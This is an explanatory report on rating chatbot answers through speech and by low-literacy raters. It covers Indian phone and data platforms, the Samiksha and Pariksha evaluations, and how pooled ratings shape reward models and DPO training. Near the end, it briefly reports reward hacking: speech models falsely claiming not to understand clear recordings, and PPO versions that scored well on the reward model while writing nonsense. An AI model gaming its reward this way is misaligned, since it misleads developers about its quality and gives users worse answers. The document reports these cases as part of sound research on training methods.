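*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found strong links between people's beliefs and their ratings of offensive language. In the first study, 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts and answered questions about their attitudes. For posts prejudiced against Black people, offensiveness ratings were lower among people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs (r = −0.51) and higher among those who thought hate speech does harm (r = 0.45). The first correlation corresponds to about a quarter of the variation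 between raters. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found links in the same directions.

It can be hard to tell whether raters disagree because they have different standards or because some of them misunderstood the text. Sap and colleagues found that more conservative raters gave higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English. Some of these raters may have disapproved of the dialect, while others may have misread a friendly remark because they didn't know the dialect.

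Raters may also express a stricter standard than they hold. In the German research, people clearly condemned remarks of the form "I have nothing against Muslims, but...", yet showed only weak physical reactions. Neitsch and Niebuhr suspect that participants gave the verdict they thought was expected, much as people do with live interviewers. But someone can sincerely find a remark unacceptable and stay calm, so a weak physical reaction is poor evidence of insincerity.

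The table shows what would probably happen to the score of 80 if a listener had given it for only one of these reasons.

| Reason for the high score | Someone explains the missed part | A different voice reads the same words |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the answer | Falls | Little change, unless the new voice is clearer |
| Heard a careless tone | Little change | Falls if the new voice sounds more serious |
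| Applies a stricter standard | Little change | Little change |

A real score can have several causes, so the developer should first make sure that the rater understood the answer, and then try another voice. Only a difference that remains after both checks should be treated as a possible difference in standards, and even that could reflect an unfamiliar scale, which reference answers can help to detect. If the rater's score is still far above 30 after these checks, the developer has to decide whose standard the model should follow, and removing the rater as unreliable would hide that decision.

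## Data platforms that reach raters through speech

A speech-first data platform could use the phone to reach weak readers who would never sign up for written work online. A developer would need these raters to listen to chatbot answers and rate them, and two Indian platforms have each done part of this. Callers to the phone forum Sangeet Swara listened to and rated songs and jokes, while workers for the data platform Karya have rated chatbot answers that they read on a screen.

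### How people can rate by phone

On any phone, callers can use a telephone menu by listening to recorded options and pressing a key to choose one. Vashistha (2019), in *Social Computing for Social Good in Low-Resource Environments*, describes an Indian service on which farmers press 1 to ask a question, 2 to hear announcements and 3 to hear radio programmes. A similar menu could collect preference judgments without requiring raters to read anything but the digits on the keypad. The system would play a user's question and two chatbot answers, then ask the rater to press 1 for the first answer, 2 for the second or 3 to hear them again.

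Long answers would make these calls slow. Two 300-word answers take four minutes to hear at 150 words a minute, and calls to Sangeet Swara averaged five minutes. Callers could record for only about one minute at a time.

A platform can also send recordings through a smartphone app and let raters reply with a voice message. Vashistha reports that an app for another Indian phone forum cut running costs by a factor of 25 and let people replay recordings offline. But people need a smartphone to use it.

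Sangeet Swara also collected spoken replies. Regular callers heard one recorded survey question at the start of each call and answered it aloud. Over ten days, 204 of 409 regular callers answered at least one question, and their free-form answers averaged 36 words. Asking one question per call spared callers a long interview, but a person had to transcribe and translate the recordings.

### Votes by keypress on Sangeet Swara

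Vashistha ran Sangeet Swara for 11 weeks. Callers recorded songs, poems and jokes, and listened to other people's. After each post, they had to press a key for "like" or "dislike". 1,521 people made 25,381 calls, recorded 5,376 posts and cast about 140,000 votes, or about 26 per post. The busiest tenth of callers made 70% of the calls, so a small group may have cast many of the votes.

The system used the votes to rank the posts. If it had used only the share of likes, a post that three out of three people liked would have beaten one that 80 out of 100 liked. Instead, it used a cautious estimate, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval:

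(p + z²/2n − z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of likes, n is the number of votes and z is 1.96. The first post scores 0.44 and the second 0.71. A separate rule decided which post to play next. Each vote reduced a post's priority by about a third, so posts with few votes were played sooner. A developer could use the same idea to spread a limited number of ratings over many chatbot answers.

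Regular callers also sorted the 50 top-ranked posts by type (song, joke, poem or other) and by whether the speaker was a man or a woman. They had to answer before reaching the main menu, and they did so in 91% of cases for type and 95% for gender. For each task, the callers' majority answer matched a researcher's on 49 of the 50 posts.

This 98% accuracy describes the group, not the individual callers. At least 33 people judged each post. If each of them had been right only 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would still have been right about 99% of the time. The tasks were also easier than checking medical advice. Vashistha reports 90% agreement between callers and researchers on the quality of a sample of recordings, which is closer to what chatbot raters judge.

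Votes on Sangeet Swara may have depended on the speaker as well as the content. Women recorded only two posts in a random sample of 100, but 20 of the 50 top-ranked posts and none of the bottom 50. Men made up 94% of callers, and some recorded compliments for the women and asked for their phone numbers. A developer who has chatbot answers read aloud should therefore use the same voice for both answers in a comparison. The platform also announced each post's current rank before playing it, which could have influenced the vote.

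About 71% of the votes were dislikes. Callers were willing to be negative, but some may have pressed "dislike" just to hear the next post, because voting early skipped the rest of the current one.

Among callers who answered a question about education, 56% had a degree or were studying for one, and only one described himself as uneducated, so speech did not mainly attract people with little schooling. Many callers had another reason to prefer speech, since 26% of those who told the researchers about themselves mentioned that they were visually impaired. A blind graduate and a sighted farmer who never went to school might both choose to rate by phone, but only the farmer's ratings would be evidence about low literacy.

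Cost was also a barrier. Calls were free for about seven weeks, and use fell sharply once callers had to pay. Callers with jobs earned a median of $960 a year. A later service, Talent Hunt, attracted about 12,000 callers with a contest, but they stopped calling once the prizes were gone. A platform for low-income raters would probably have to pay for raters' calls as well as their ratings.

### Karya's workers and their pay

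Karya pays people, many of them in rural or low-income communities, to create and check data for AI developers through an Android app. According to Karya's *End of The Year 2025*, 134,565 workers had joined by January 2026, and 58.1% of its workforce were women. Karya had paid them $3.2 million in total, or about $24 per registered worker and 5 cents for each of the 65 million completed tasks. The five workers whose earnings appear in the report had made between $333 and $3,000, so they are far from typical, and many others presumably registered but did little work.

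In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) paid Karya's workers 10 rupees for each judgment, which took about five minutes, so workers earned about 120 rupees an hour (roughly $1.40 at the time). The researchers describe Karya's pay as several times India's minimum wage. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pilot for a later project called Samiksha paid 20 rupees per evaluation and 10 per question written.

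Paying by the item puts slow readers at a disadvantage. At 10 rupees an item, someone who needs ten minutes for a five-minute judgment earns 60 rupees an hour instead of 120. Listeners would also earn less, since they generally take longer than readers. A platform that wants both groups could pay by the hour or set a higher rate for audio tasks.

Karya has worked with the Aapti Institute on a code of conduct that covers fair pay, informed consent and complaints. Several workers in Karya's report say they value earning from home while looking after children. These are Karya's own accounts of its working conditions, and independent evidence would be more convincing.

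The report doesn't show how much of the work is recording speech rather than judging outputs. Nearly 48,000 people contributed recordings to Project Vaani, a collection of Indian dialects, while the Samiksha pilot had 23 raters. Karya also lists evaluation among the areas it has begun shifting its attention to. Judging outputs is therefore probably a small share of the work, but people outside Karya can't calculate that share from these figures.

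### Do Karya's raters have to read?

In the published studies of chatbot answers, raters read the answers. Watts and colleagues showed workers a question and two answers on a smartphone, and the workers tapped their choice and then explained it aloud. In an earlier report on the same project, also called *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues say they cut the answers to 300 words to make them easier to judge on a phone.

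In the full *Samiksha* study, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues asked raters to look for spelling mistakes, which a listener could not do. Some raters complained that an answer mixed Tamil and Latin letters. Raters in these studies therefore still had to read the answers, even though speech was part of the answer channel.

The raters' reading ability is unknown. Watts and colleagues recorded that the raters were native speakers but collected no other personal details. The earlier report describes Karya's workers as people who "represent the average Indian", but this is hard to accept for the raters without information on their schooling or income.

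The Samiksha pilot offers slightly more evidence. Hamna and colleagues report the education of the 15 people who wrote questions, 14 of whom were undergraduates or graduates. Twelve of the 15 also worked as raters, so at least 11 of the 23 raters had an undergraduate or graduate education, and at most 12 could have had little schooling.

### How Samiksha works

Samiksha is a joint project of Karya, Microsoft Research India and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that promotes public involvement in AI governance and helped design the study. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* illustrates the aim with the example of a woman who asks, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a husband who sometimes hits her, without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the law. The reply is accurate,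 but it ignores her dilemma and is partly in the wrong language.

The researchers began by asking 14 civil-society groups that worked on health, law, finance or education what people want to know and what makes a reply good or bad. Half had already launched their own chatbots. The researchers turned the interviews into a list of topics, and Karya's workers wrote questions on these topics that they might ask themselves. One question was how to keep diabetes in check without tablets. Language experts rejected questions that were too general or sounded like an exam, which left 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English.

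Seventeen models then answered the questions, and people rated 14 of them, making about 150,000 assessments. In each assessment, a rater either chose the better of two answers or gave a single answer one to three points on each of four measures.

| Measure | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content quality | No faults | One fault | Two or more faults |
| Language quality | No faults | One fault | Two or more faults |
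| Trust | Would trust it completely | Would trust it after checking | Would want an expert to check it |
| Local knowledge | Complete | Partial | None |

The possible content faults were irrelevant information, not fully answering the question, being too long or repetitive, and being too short or missing details. The possible language faults were spelling or grammar mistakes, poor word choice, awkward flow, and unclear meaning. The overall score was the average of the four measures.

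Under these rules, one spelling mistake in an otherwise perfect answer lowers its overall score by 0.25 points, the same as the gap between the best and worst models' averages (2.68 and 2.43). But an answer with four content faults scores no lower than an answer with two.

Raters who couldn't judge an answer's local knowledge could choose a separate option, which the scoring rules record as −1. If Bhat and colleagues included the −1 in the average, an answer with full marks on the other measures would score 2, while the same answer rated as having no local knowledge would score 2.5. They may have left these cases out, but they do not say.

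The researchers also held workshops with 11 experts from civil-society groups. The Collective Intelligence Project says that expert review confirmed the raters' assessments. Bhat and colleagues report the experts' comments on the answers but give no figure for how often experts and raters agreed.

### Three changes after the pilot

The pilot tested three models in three languages, on health questions only. Raters chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for whether an answer was clear, helpful, accurate and complete, and recorded a voice note to explain each rating. Bhat and colleagues changed three parts of this design for the full study.

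They kept the spoken explanation only for local knowledge, because raters had found it difficult and time-consuming to explain all four ratings. This was a sensible choice, because a rater might mention that the nearest bank is three hours away, which a list of faults is unlikely to include. The pilot had no group that typed its explanations, so we can't tell whether raters struggled because speaking was harder than typing or because four explanations were too many.

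They also replaced the question about accuracy with one about trust, because people without expert knowledge had struggled to judge whether answers were correct. Anyone can say whether they would trust an answer, but they might give a top trust score to a confident answer that states the wrong dose of a medicine. In an audio version, a reassuring voice could plausibly raise trust further without making the answer more accurate.

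The third change replaced general questions about quality with lists of faults. Most pilot raters had given top marks for relevance and completeness, and the researchers couldn't tell why the others had given lower marks. A list of faults shows the reason and may suit people who find abstract scales confusing. It would be awkward by telephone, though, because a listener would have to remember several faults and choose all that applied. A phone version could ask about one fault at a time, with a keypress for yes or no.

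The full study also added languages, subjects and models. Any difference between its ratings and the pilot's could therefore have several causes besides the smaller role for speech.

### Where people and LLM judges disagreed

In Samiksha, four language models also served as judges, using the same scoring rules as the human raters. Bhat and colleagues compared the human and LLM rankings of 14 models using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.27, which means that people and LLM judges agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. With so few models, that is not clearly better than chance.

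In the pilot, Hamna and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.13 between human and LLM scores for individual answers. The two LLM judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other, at about 0.40.

OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the largest disagreement in the full study.

| GPT-5's rank | Human raters | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for single answers | Last of 14 | First of 17 |
| Choices between two answers | Second of 14 | First of 14 |

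Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that LLM judges favour patterns in GPT-5's writing that people don't value. But human raters often preferred GPT-5 when they saw its answer beside another model's, so the conflict is partly between two ways of asking people for their opinion.

One possible explanation is that GPT-5's answers were detailed but wordy and full of jargon. Such an answer could be marked down on a checklist and still be more useful than its rival. The researchers found this wordiness and jargon when they read a sample of answers, but they didn't test whether it caused the difference in rank.

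The two methods also gave different impressions of the models as a group. Single answers scored an average of 2.57 out of 3, which seems high. But when people compared two answers, they called both bad in 23.8% of cases and both good in only 0.6%. A researcher who collected single-answer scores by speech and comparisons in writing could easily mistake this kind of difference for an effect of speech.

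### The earlier Pariksha study

Pariksha compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, but with only 20 questions per language. Watts and colleagues collected 21,690 comparisons between two answers and 8,640 scores for single answers. Three people made each comparison or score, for a total of about 90,000 human judgments, and GPT-4 judged the same material. The table shows agreement on individual judgments as kappa and agreement between model rankings as Kendall's tau.

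| | Comparisons | Single answers |
|---|---|---|
| People with one another (kappa) | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| People with GPT-4 (kappa) | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Model rankings, people and GPT-4 (tau) | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Pariksha's tau of 0.76 means that people and GPT-4 put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, far more than in Samiksha. Many of Pariksha's pairs were easy to rank because its models ranged from GPT-4o to small models that sometimes wrote gibberish. Samiksha left models with unusable answers out of the human ratings, and the remaining models had similar scores. The lower agreement in Samiksha therefore doesn't show that LLM judges became worse.

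GPT-4 agreed least with people on questions about local culture, such as why film stars enter politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka. When people thought both answers contained invented facts, GPT-4 still preferred one of them in 87% of cases, compared with 53% for people. People and GPT-4 both favoured longer answers, though people did so slightly more.

Watts and colleagues asked three raters per language about the work. Most found it easier to compare two answers than to score one, partly because scoring required them to check online for invented facts. Someone who cannot read would struggle to do this, so comparisons seem the better starting point for a spoken task. For ethical reasons, the researchers used GPT-4 instead of people to judge toxic outputs, so Pariksha contains no human judgments of harm.

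Pariksha and Samiksha don't isolate the effect of literacy or speech on ratings. They report no reading test, and no comparable group heard the same answers instead of reading them. Karya could add a reading test and a listening group to a later study.

### Similar work in Africa and elsewhere

The closest African work concerns people who use spoken AI services, not raters. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five services in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that farmers can reach by phone, WhatsApp or an app. In one example, a farmer calls and asks in Swahili when to plant beans. Software transcribes the question and translates it into English, and a language model writes an answer using a weather forecast and planting guides. The software then translates the answer into Swahili and reads it aloud, five to eight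 seconds after the question.

In a survey of more than 800 users, 33% said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling were more likely to say so. Listening may therefore not remove all of the difficulty. The evidence is indirect because some of the services also use text and the survey asked about the service as a whole. Also, 30% of the respondents had higher education, a larger share than among small farmers in general.

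If these farmers rated individual answers, a low score could reflect bad advice, a poor translation or an unclear voice. Developers would need to keep the original English answer, the Swahili text and the recording to find out which one caused it.

Karya's platform is now in use in Kenya and Ethiopia, with pilots in South Africa and Bangladesh, but Karya reports no ratings of chatbot answers from these countries. The Collective Intelligence Project says, without giving figures, that a small version of Samiksha in Sri Lanka found major gaps in how models perform there. It also says that Brazil and Uganda are interested in the method.

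Results from Karya's work with Anthropic do not appear to be public either. Karya's *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input* announces a partnership to evaluate conversational AI in India. Its figures (90,000 human evaluations, 30 models and ten languages) match Pariksha's, so they probably describe that earlier study. The Collective Intelligence Project also planned to launch benchmarks with Anthropic at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, but its announcement doesn't mention whether any raters would listen to the answers.

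## What changed ratings do to reward models and trained models

A developer who collects ratings by phone will probably add them to a larger set from people who read the answers, then train one reward model on everything. Suppose that 70% of readers prefer answer A to answer B, but only 40% of listeners do. If readers supply 80% of the ratings, 64% of all choices favour A (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40%). These figures are hypothetical. Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards gives the difference in reward that fits them:

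rA − rB = ln(0.64 / 0.36) = 0.58

| Share of ratings from readers | Choices favouring A | Reward gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 80% | 64% | +0.58 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 33% | 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |

Ratings from listeners alone would give B a higher reward than A. In a mixed pool, B would get the higher reward only if listeners supplied more than two-thirds of the ratings. With a smaller share from listeners, A would still lead, but by less.

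A small reward gap can greatly change what the model writes. Direct preference optimisation has a setting, β, that controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. An exact fit to the ratings would multiply the odds of writing A instead of B by exp(gap / β). At β = 0.1, a common value, fitting the mixed pool's ratings would multiply the odds by about 300, while fitting the listeners' ratings alone would divide them by nearly 60. After fitting the mixed pool, a model that had been equally likely to write either answer would write A more than 99% of the time, even though 36% of the ratings favoured B. Real training stops well short of an exact fit, so the shift would be smaller.

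### What a pooled dataset hides

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects ratings but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's channel and literacy are usually hidden context.

Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly and harms poorer ones a great deal. The ratings record which answer each person preferred, but not how much it mattered. Weak readers could be harmed in the same way if most raters slightly prefer a detailed answer that a minority cannot follow at all.

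Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and every pair compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others. The majority's first choice always wins when there are two answers, but it can lose when there are three. Suppose 60% of raters are good readers who rank a detailed answer first, a short one second and a vague one last, while the other 40% rank them short, vague, detailed. The short answer then scores 70% and the detailed one 60%, so the reward model ranks the short answer first even though most raters prefer the detailed one.

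| Answer | Preferred to detailed | Preferred to short | Preferred to vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short answer gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer the detailed one. If the good readers all falsely claimed to prefer the vague answer to the short one, the short answer's average would fall to 40% and the detailed answer would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

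Some differences between listeners and readers would have less effect than these examples suggest, because a reward model can apply to new prompts only what it can predict from the text. It could learn that listeners give less credit for length if they did so on every topic. But if listening shifts preferences in opposite directions on different prompts, with no pattern visible in the text, the ratings will look noisy and the rewards will move closer together.

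### When score gaps become labels

Some developers convert scores into choices. If the gap between two scores exceeds a cut-off, the higher-scoring answer wins, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie. When raters in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment named a winner, the median gap was 20 points for listeners and 34 for readers. A cut-off of 25 points would therefore turn more than half of the listeners' preferences into ties, but fewer than half of the readers'. The shares would be about 58% for listeners and 36% for readers if the gaps follow a gamma distribution fitted to the reported means and medians.

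If the developer discards ties, listeners lose influence. In the hypothetical pool, their share of the ratings would fall from 20% to 14%, and A's lead would grow from 0.58 to 0.65. If the developer counts each tie as half a vote for each answer, listeners' ratings alone would produce a gap of −0.17 instead of −0.41. Both calculations assume that the cut-off removes preferences for A and B at the same rate.

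That assumption can fail. Suppose six listeners prefer B by 20 points and three prefer A by 40. A 25-point cut-off removes all six votes for B, so the result changes from 6–3 for B to 3–0 for A, even though the cut-off cannot reverse any one person's preference.

### SpeechPref and the models trained on it

The most direct evidence that listeners' judgments can change a model comes from Cho and colleagues (2024), who collected SpeechPref, a set of about 20,000 pairs of answers. To get answers that suited speech to different degrees, they generated some with combinations of three models, four sets of instructions and three levels of randomness, and added others written by people. The 71 raters, from countries where English is the main language, heard each request and both answers in full without seeing the text. They chose the better answer and said how much better it was. "Negligibly better"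 counted as a tie.

Cho and colleagues used these choices to train two small open models, Falcon 7B and OLMo 7B. They did this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a reward model, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They also tested written instructions with a few example answers, with and without training.

Combining DPO with instructions and examples worked best. New listeners rated the adapted models' answers as better than or tied with the original models' in 76.2% of comparisons, according to the paper's abstract (the introduction says 75.3%). The combined method also beat instructions and examples without DPO, with win rates 19 points above loss rates for OLMo and 10 points for Falcon. Each comparison used only 60 pairs, so these leads have a margin of error of about 20 points if each pair received one verdict. Training plausibly adds something to good instructions,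 but this is uncertain.

| Version | Words | Reading ease (higher is easier) | Unspeakable characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, original | 211 | 51 | 9.2 |
| OLMo, instructions and examples | 109 | 49 | 3.3 |
| OLMo, DPO | 175 | 51 | 5.7 |
| OLMo, both | 96 | 52 | 2.9 |
| Falcon, original | 45 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Falcon, instructions and examples | 48 | 62 | 0.4 |
| Falcon, DPO | 41 | 65 | 0.3 |
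| Falcon, both | 51 | 70 | 0.8 |

The original OLMo wrote long answers with many brackets, bullets and other symbols that can't be spoken aloud. Instructions and examples shortened its answers far more than training did. Falcon's answers were already short, and they mainly became easier to read.

Training also caused some problems. The adapted Falcon answered only "Portugal" when asked which nation had once ruled Goa, and listeners preferred a longer answer from GPT-4 that added some background. Falcon sometimes asked a follow-up question without answering the request. Some versions trained with PPO scored highly on the reward model but wrote nonsense or repeated one pattern of answer, so the researchers had to read samples before choosing a version. The reward scores also suggested a much larger advantage for DPO over instructions than listeners found.

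Prompting improved GPT-4 without any training. When it was given instructions, with or without examples, listeners preferred its answers to those of the unprompted GPT-4, or rated the two equal, up to 88.3% of the time. The prompted GPT-4 also beat the best version of Falcon. Instructions are therefore an easier alternative to collecting listeners' ratings, though GPT-4 still included lists or symbols that can't be read aloud in 13.6% of its answers, compared with 1.2% for the trained Falcon.

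The experiment shows that a model trained on listeners' choices can please other listeners. It doesn't show how much of the change came from listening, because Cho and colleagues didn't train a second model on readers' choices between the same 20,000 pairs. Readers might also have rewarded OLMo for shorter answers with fewer symbols. The raters answered written survey questions, so they could read.

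### Later training with fewer human listeners

More recent projects often replace listeners' votes with automatic scores. In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated SpeechPref into Japanese and added pairs of answers that a language model had scored for how well they suited speech. They kept an AI-scored pair only if the better answer scored at least 90 out of 100 and more than 1.5 times the other's score. An LLM judge then scored the trained model from 1 to 5 on 34 spoken-style questions.

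| Version | Score for spoken style | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.91 | 326 |
| Instructions to write for speech | 2.94 | 66 |
| Training | 2.97 | 302 |
| Both | 3.44 | 78 |

Most of the shortening again came from instructions, but the score rose clearly only when Zhao and colleagues combined instructions with training. On a similar test with written-style reference answers, training lowered the score from 3.97 to 3.78, so adapting a model for listeners may make it slightly worse for readers. No listeners rated the trained model's answers, and translating SpeechPref assumes that English listeners' preferences also hold in Japanese.

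*SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model for spoken conversation on labels set by rules. In some of its 13,356 pairs, the rules always labeled a recording of real people as better than a synthetic version of the same conversation. In the others, they always labeled casual wording as better than formal wording. The reward model picked the real recording 96.6% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini picked the casual wording 98.8% of the time.

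These figures measure how well a model follows the rules, but listeners' preferences may not match those rules. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, listeners said they would rather talk to the synthetic voice than to a human actor in 36% of comparisons, all of which would have been mislabelled by a rule that real speech always wins. For the most popular synthetic voice, the share was 49%.

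*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) used AI feedback to build 165,700 preference pairs from recorded telephone conversations, far more than SpeechPref's 20,000. *WavAlign* (2026) used human listeners to test a trained speech model. They compared 80 pairs of replies from before and after training, and preferred the trained version 68.8% of the time and the original 17.5%. The researchers warn that preference training can weaken what a speech model has learned about meaning and make its voice drift.

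Research on audio preferences is still scarce. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 500 papers and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Half of those were about recognising emotions, and only three about aligning speech models. The true number is higher, because the search took place in March 2025, left out the terms "speech" and "spoken", and included only the most-cited fifth of preprints.

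The review also describes two speech models that learned to earn high rewards without improving. One responded to clear recordings by saying it couldn't understand them, and the other spoke slowly and pronounced every word so carefully that it sounded unnatural.

### Remedies and their costs

Broukhim and colleagues recommend a separate cut-off for each channel. On the fitted curves, a cut-off of about 13 points for listeners would exclude the same share of preferences as one of 25 points for readers. To set the cut-offs, a developer needs only a sample of scores from each group. But the right cut-off depends on the set-up, since listeners' gaps were much wider when two voices read out the earlier conversation than when one did. A lower cut-off for listeners could also let in more noise. Nobody has tested whether a listener's 13-point gap is as repeatable as a reader's 25-point gap.

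Training on the scores themselves avoids the cut-off and keeps information about how strongly raters felt. The developer can also correct scores for order effects afterwards, which is much harder with a simple choice. However, a listener's typical gap of 20 points would still count for less than a reader's 34. Rescaling each rater's scores would help, but needs many ratings from each person. Continuous scores also suit a slider better than a phone keypad, and experienced raters better than people who are new to scales.

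Varying which answer comes first takes almost no effort, but it balances the effect of order only on average, so a developer with one rating per pair still gets noisier labels. A developer who records the order can at least correct for it later.

Extra raters are much more expensive. At the $12 an hour that Broukhim and colleagues paid, a listener's judgment costs about 45 cents and a reader's about 26 cents. One listener for each of 20,000 pairs would cost about $9,000, and nine would cost about $82,000, before any platform fees. The researchers therefore suggest using AI scores to decide how many raters each pair gets. A pair would get two raters if the AI scores differed by more than 9 points for audio or 23 for text, and three otherwise.

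The estimated saving is 33% on pairs that need only two raters. Only about a fifth of the pairs met that condition, so the saving across the whole dataset would be closer to 7%. The method could also assign too few raters to pairs on which the AI is confident but low-literacy raters would disagree.

Recording each rater's channel and reading level would make part of the hidden context visible. The channel is easy to record, but a reading test takes time, could embarrass people, and creates personal data that the developer has to protect. With these data, the developer can check whether the groups prefer different answers, though the results will be uncertain for small groups. The trained model also needs input indicating which preferences to apply. An app can detect whether it is reading an answer aloud, but guessing how well a user reads would be intrusive and often wrong.

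Separate reward models would stop readers from outvoting listeners, but they would also divide the data. If listeners rated a fifth of 20,000 pairs, their model would have only 4,000 to learn from. A single model that takes the channel as an extra input would avoid this split. Lu and colleagues did something similar, using different instructions to make one reward model judge either the sound or the style of a conversation.

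Another option needs no information about the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Their method detected the conflict in a dataset where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. For a chatbot's detailed answer, a developer could take a wide range as a sign that people disagree about it. The range wouldn't show whether they disagree because some listened to the answer, some read poorly, or some wanted a different kind of answer.

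LLM judges are the cheapest substitute for listeners. GPT-4o's audio scores differed from listeners' average scores by about 12 points per answer, while a typical preference was 20 points. This error matters less when comparing two answers, because GPT-4o scored answers about 10 points higher than listeners overall, and leniency that applies equally to both answers cancels out. The greater weakness is that nobody appears to have checked these judges against low-literacy listeners. Samiksha's LLM judges also agreed only weakly with its human raters about which models were best. Automatic voice measures can mislead too. In the customer-service study, none of three automatic naturalness scores predicted which voice listeners would rather talk to.

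### Whose preference should count?

Most of these remedies depend on the developer knowing which differences to correct and which to keep. Suppose someone asks how long cooked rice keeps. Answer A says three or four days in the fridge, and adds that the rice must be cooled quickly and reheated until it steams. Answer B says only "three or four days in the fridge". A low-literacy rater prefers B because it is easier to follow. The developer has to decide whether that preference is a mistake to correct or a difference to keep.

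*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that the answer depends on the rater's role. In the extension role, raters apply the developer's own judgment to more cases than the developer has time to consider. OpenAI's researchers described their work this way in 2022, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In the evidence role, raters supply information the developer lacks, about the facts or what a community thinks. In the authority role, raters help decide how the model should behave because they represent the public.

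| Role | Who should rate | What the preference for B means |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | An error, if the developer wants complete answers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Weak evidence that the missing advice is unimportant |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample | Good evidence of what some users want |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | A vote that the developer should respect, within limits |

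In the extension role, the developer can overrule the rater or choose someone else. But a rater's preference for short answers would be correct if the developer wanted them for people who listen on the phone, so even in this role an unusual rating isn't always an error.

If the rating is treated as evidence about facts, the preference doesn't settle whether fast cooling matters, which is a question for a food-safety expert. But it may show something the expert doesn't know, such as that people cannot follow answer A, in which case its safety advice won't protect them.

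Ratings used as evidence about preferences should be weighted so that each group of raters counts in proportion to its share of users. If weak readers are 25% of users but supply only 5% of the ratings, each of their ratings would have to count about six times as much as one from a good reader. One person's unusual taste could have a large effect when so few raters carry that much weight, so recruiting more weak readers would be better than relying on weights.

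Unusual views are most protected when raters have authority over how a chatbot behaves, but Coyne attaches conditions. A single rater has no special right to decide. The group of raters must be random or representative, and the developer must agree to respect its decisions. The group's vote also does not change whether a way of storing rice is safe.

Coyne also describes how developers can defeat their own purpose by mixing roles. A company might recruit weak readers to represent their communities, then remove those who disagree with its answers or with the majority. The remaining raters would represent only people who already agreed with the company. If the company then advertised that the community had shaped its model, it would be shifting responsibility to people whose views it had filtered out.

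Coyne proposes dividing the judgment into parts and treating each differently. For the rice answers, a food expert could judge what the answer must include, and a representative group of users could say which version they can follow. He would leave style mainly to the developer, who has an interest in how its product sounds. That seems reasonable for a cheerful or formal tone but less convincing for length, because a long answer can prevent a weak reader from using the advice at all.

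Dividing the judgment costs more, and Coyne leaves open how much each part should count, so the developer still has to decide that. Dividing it also assumes that the rater understood both answers, which the developer should check first.

Sometimes a better answer removes the conflict. "Cool it quickly, keep it in the fridge for three or four days, and reheat it until it steams" includes everything in A and is almost as easy to follow as B. A developer who only asks raters to choose between A and B may never learn that they would have preferred this answer.
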